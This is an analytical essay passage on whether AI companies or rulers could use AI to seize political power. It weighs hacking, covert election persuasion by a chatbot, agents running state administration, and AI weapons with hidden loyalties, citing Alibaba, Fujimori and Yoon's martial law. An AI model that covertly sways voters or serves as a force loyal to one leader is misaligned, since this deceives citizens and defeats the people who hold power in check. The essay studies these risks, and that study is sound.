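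An American regulator could not have acted as freely as Beijing, because no independent court could block Beijing's decisions. But even Beijing seems to have found that it needed investors. As growth slowed, the government promised more support for private companies in 2023, and in February 2025 Xi Jinping invited Ma to a meeting with business leaders. This fits Lindblom's argument better than Bremmer's, since Ma regained some favour without regaining control of Ant.

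### What a company's own agents could supply

Western Union, SpaceX and Alibaba all depended on people they could not command. AI could reduce that dependence by doing work that once required a state's staff.

The evidence is strongest for hacking, though most of it comes from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own tests. A company could use its models to disable police communications while it seized something more valuable. But an attack on a country's networks doesn't give the attacker control of its government. Russia attacked Ukraine's communications at the start of its invasion, but the Ukrainian army kept fighting.

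Persuasion is less certain. Conversations with chatbots have changed people's stated political opinions in experiments, and a small effect could decide a close election. George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes out of about 6 million in 2000. If half of those voters had used one assistant and it had switched one in 500 of them from Bush to Gore, the margin would have moved by 12,000 votes. Whether an assistant could do this in a real campaign, unnoticed and against competing messages, is conjecture. The winner would also have legal power over the company and might not continue to favor it.

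AI agents can already do some routine administrative work, though people still had to step in on many of OpenAI's longer research tasks. A company with enough agents might process a whole country's taxes without hiring any officials. But it would still need banks and taxpayers to accept its demands as lawful, and extra labour can't guarantee that.

None of this replaces armed force. A company without an army would need weapons with the hidden loyalties that Forethought describes, and there is no public evidence that any weapon now in service has them.

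### The ruler with no market share

Market concentration figures can also understate the danger posed by a head of government, who has no share of any market in Akimitsu's ranking but already has police, soldiers, officials and a legal claim to their obedience. A company attempting political domination would have to survive the state's response, which a head of government partly controls.

Peru's president, Alberto Fujimori, dissolved Congress and suspended the courts in April 1992 with the army's support. South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, tried something similar on 3 December 2024, when he declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Some soldiers held back, and enough legislators got inside to reject the decree by 190 votes to none. Yoon lifted martial law about six hours after declaring it, and the Constitutional Court removed him from office in April 2025.

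Yoon held the presidency but could not count on the soldiers. AI forces loyal to one leader could remove that obstacle, and a company with a very small market share might supply them. A contractor with 1 percent of all model sales that supplied every autonomous weapon in the army would be far more useful to such a president than a company with 40 percent of the world's chatbot users.
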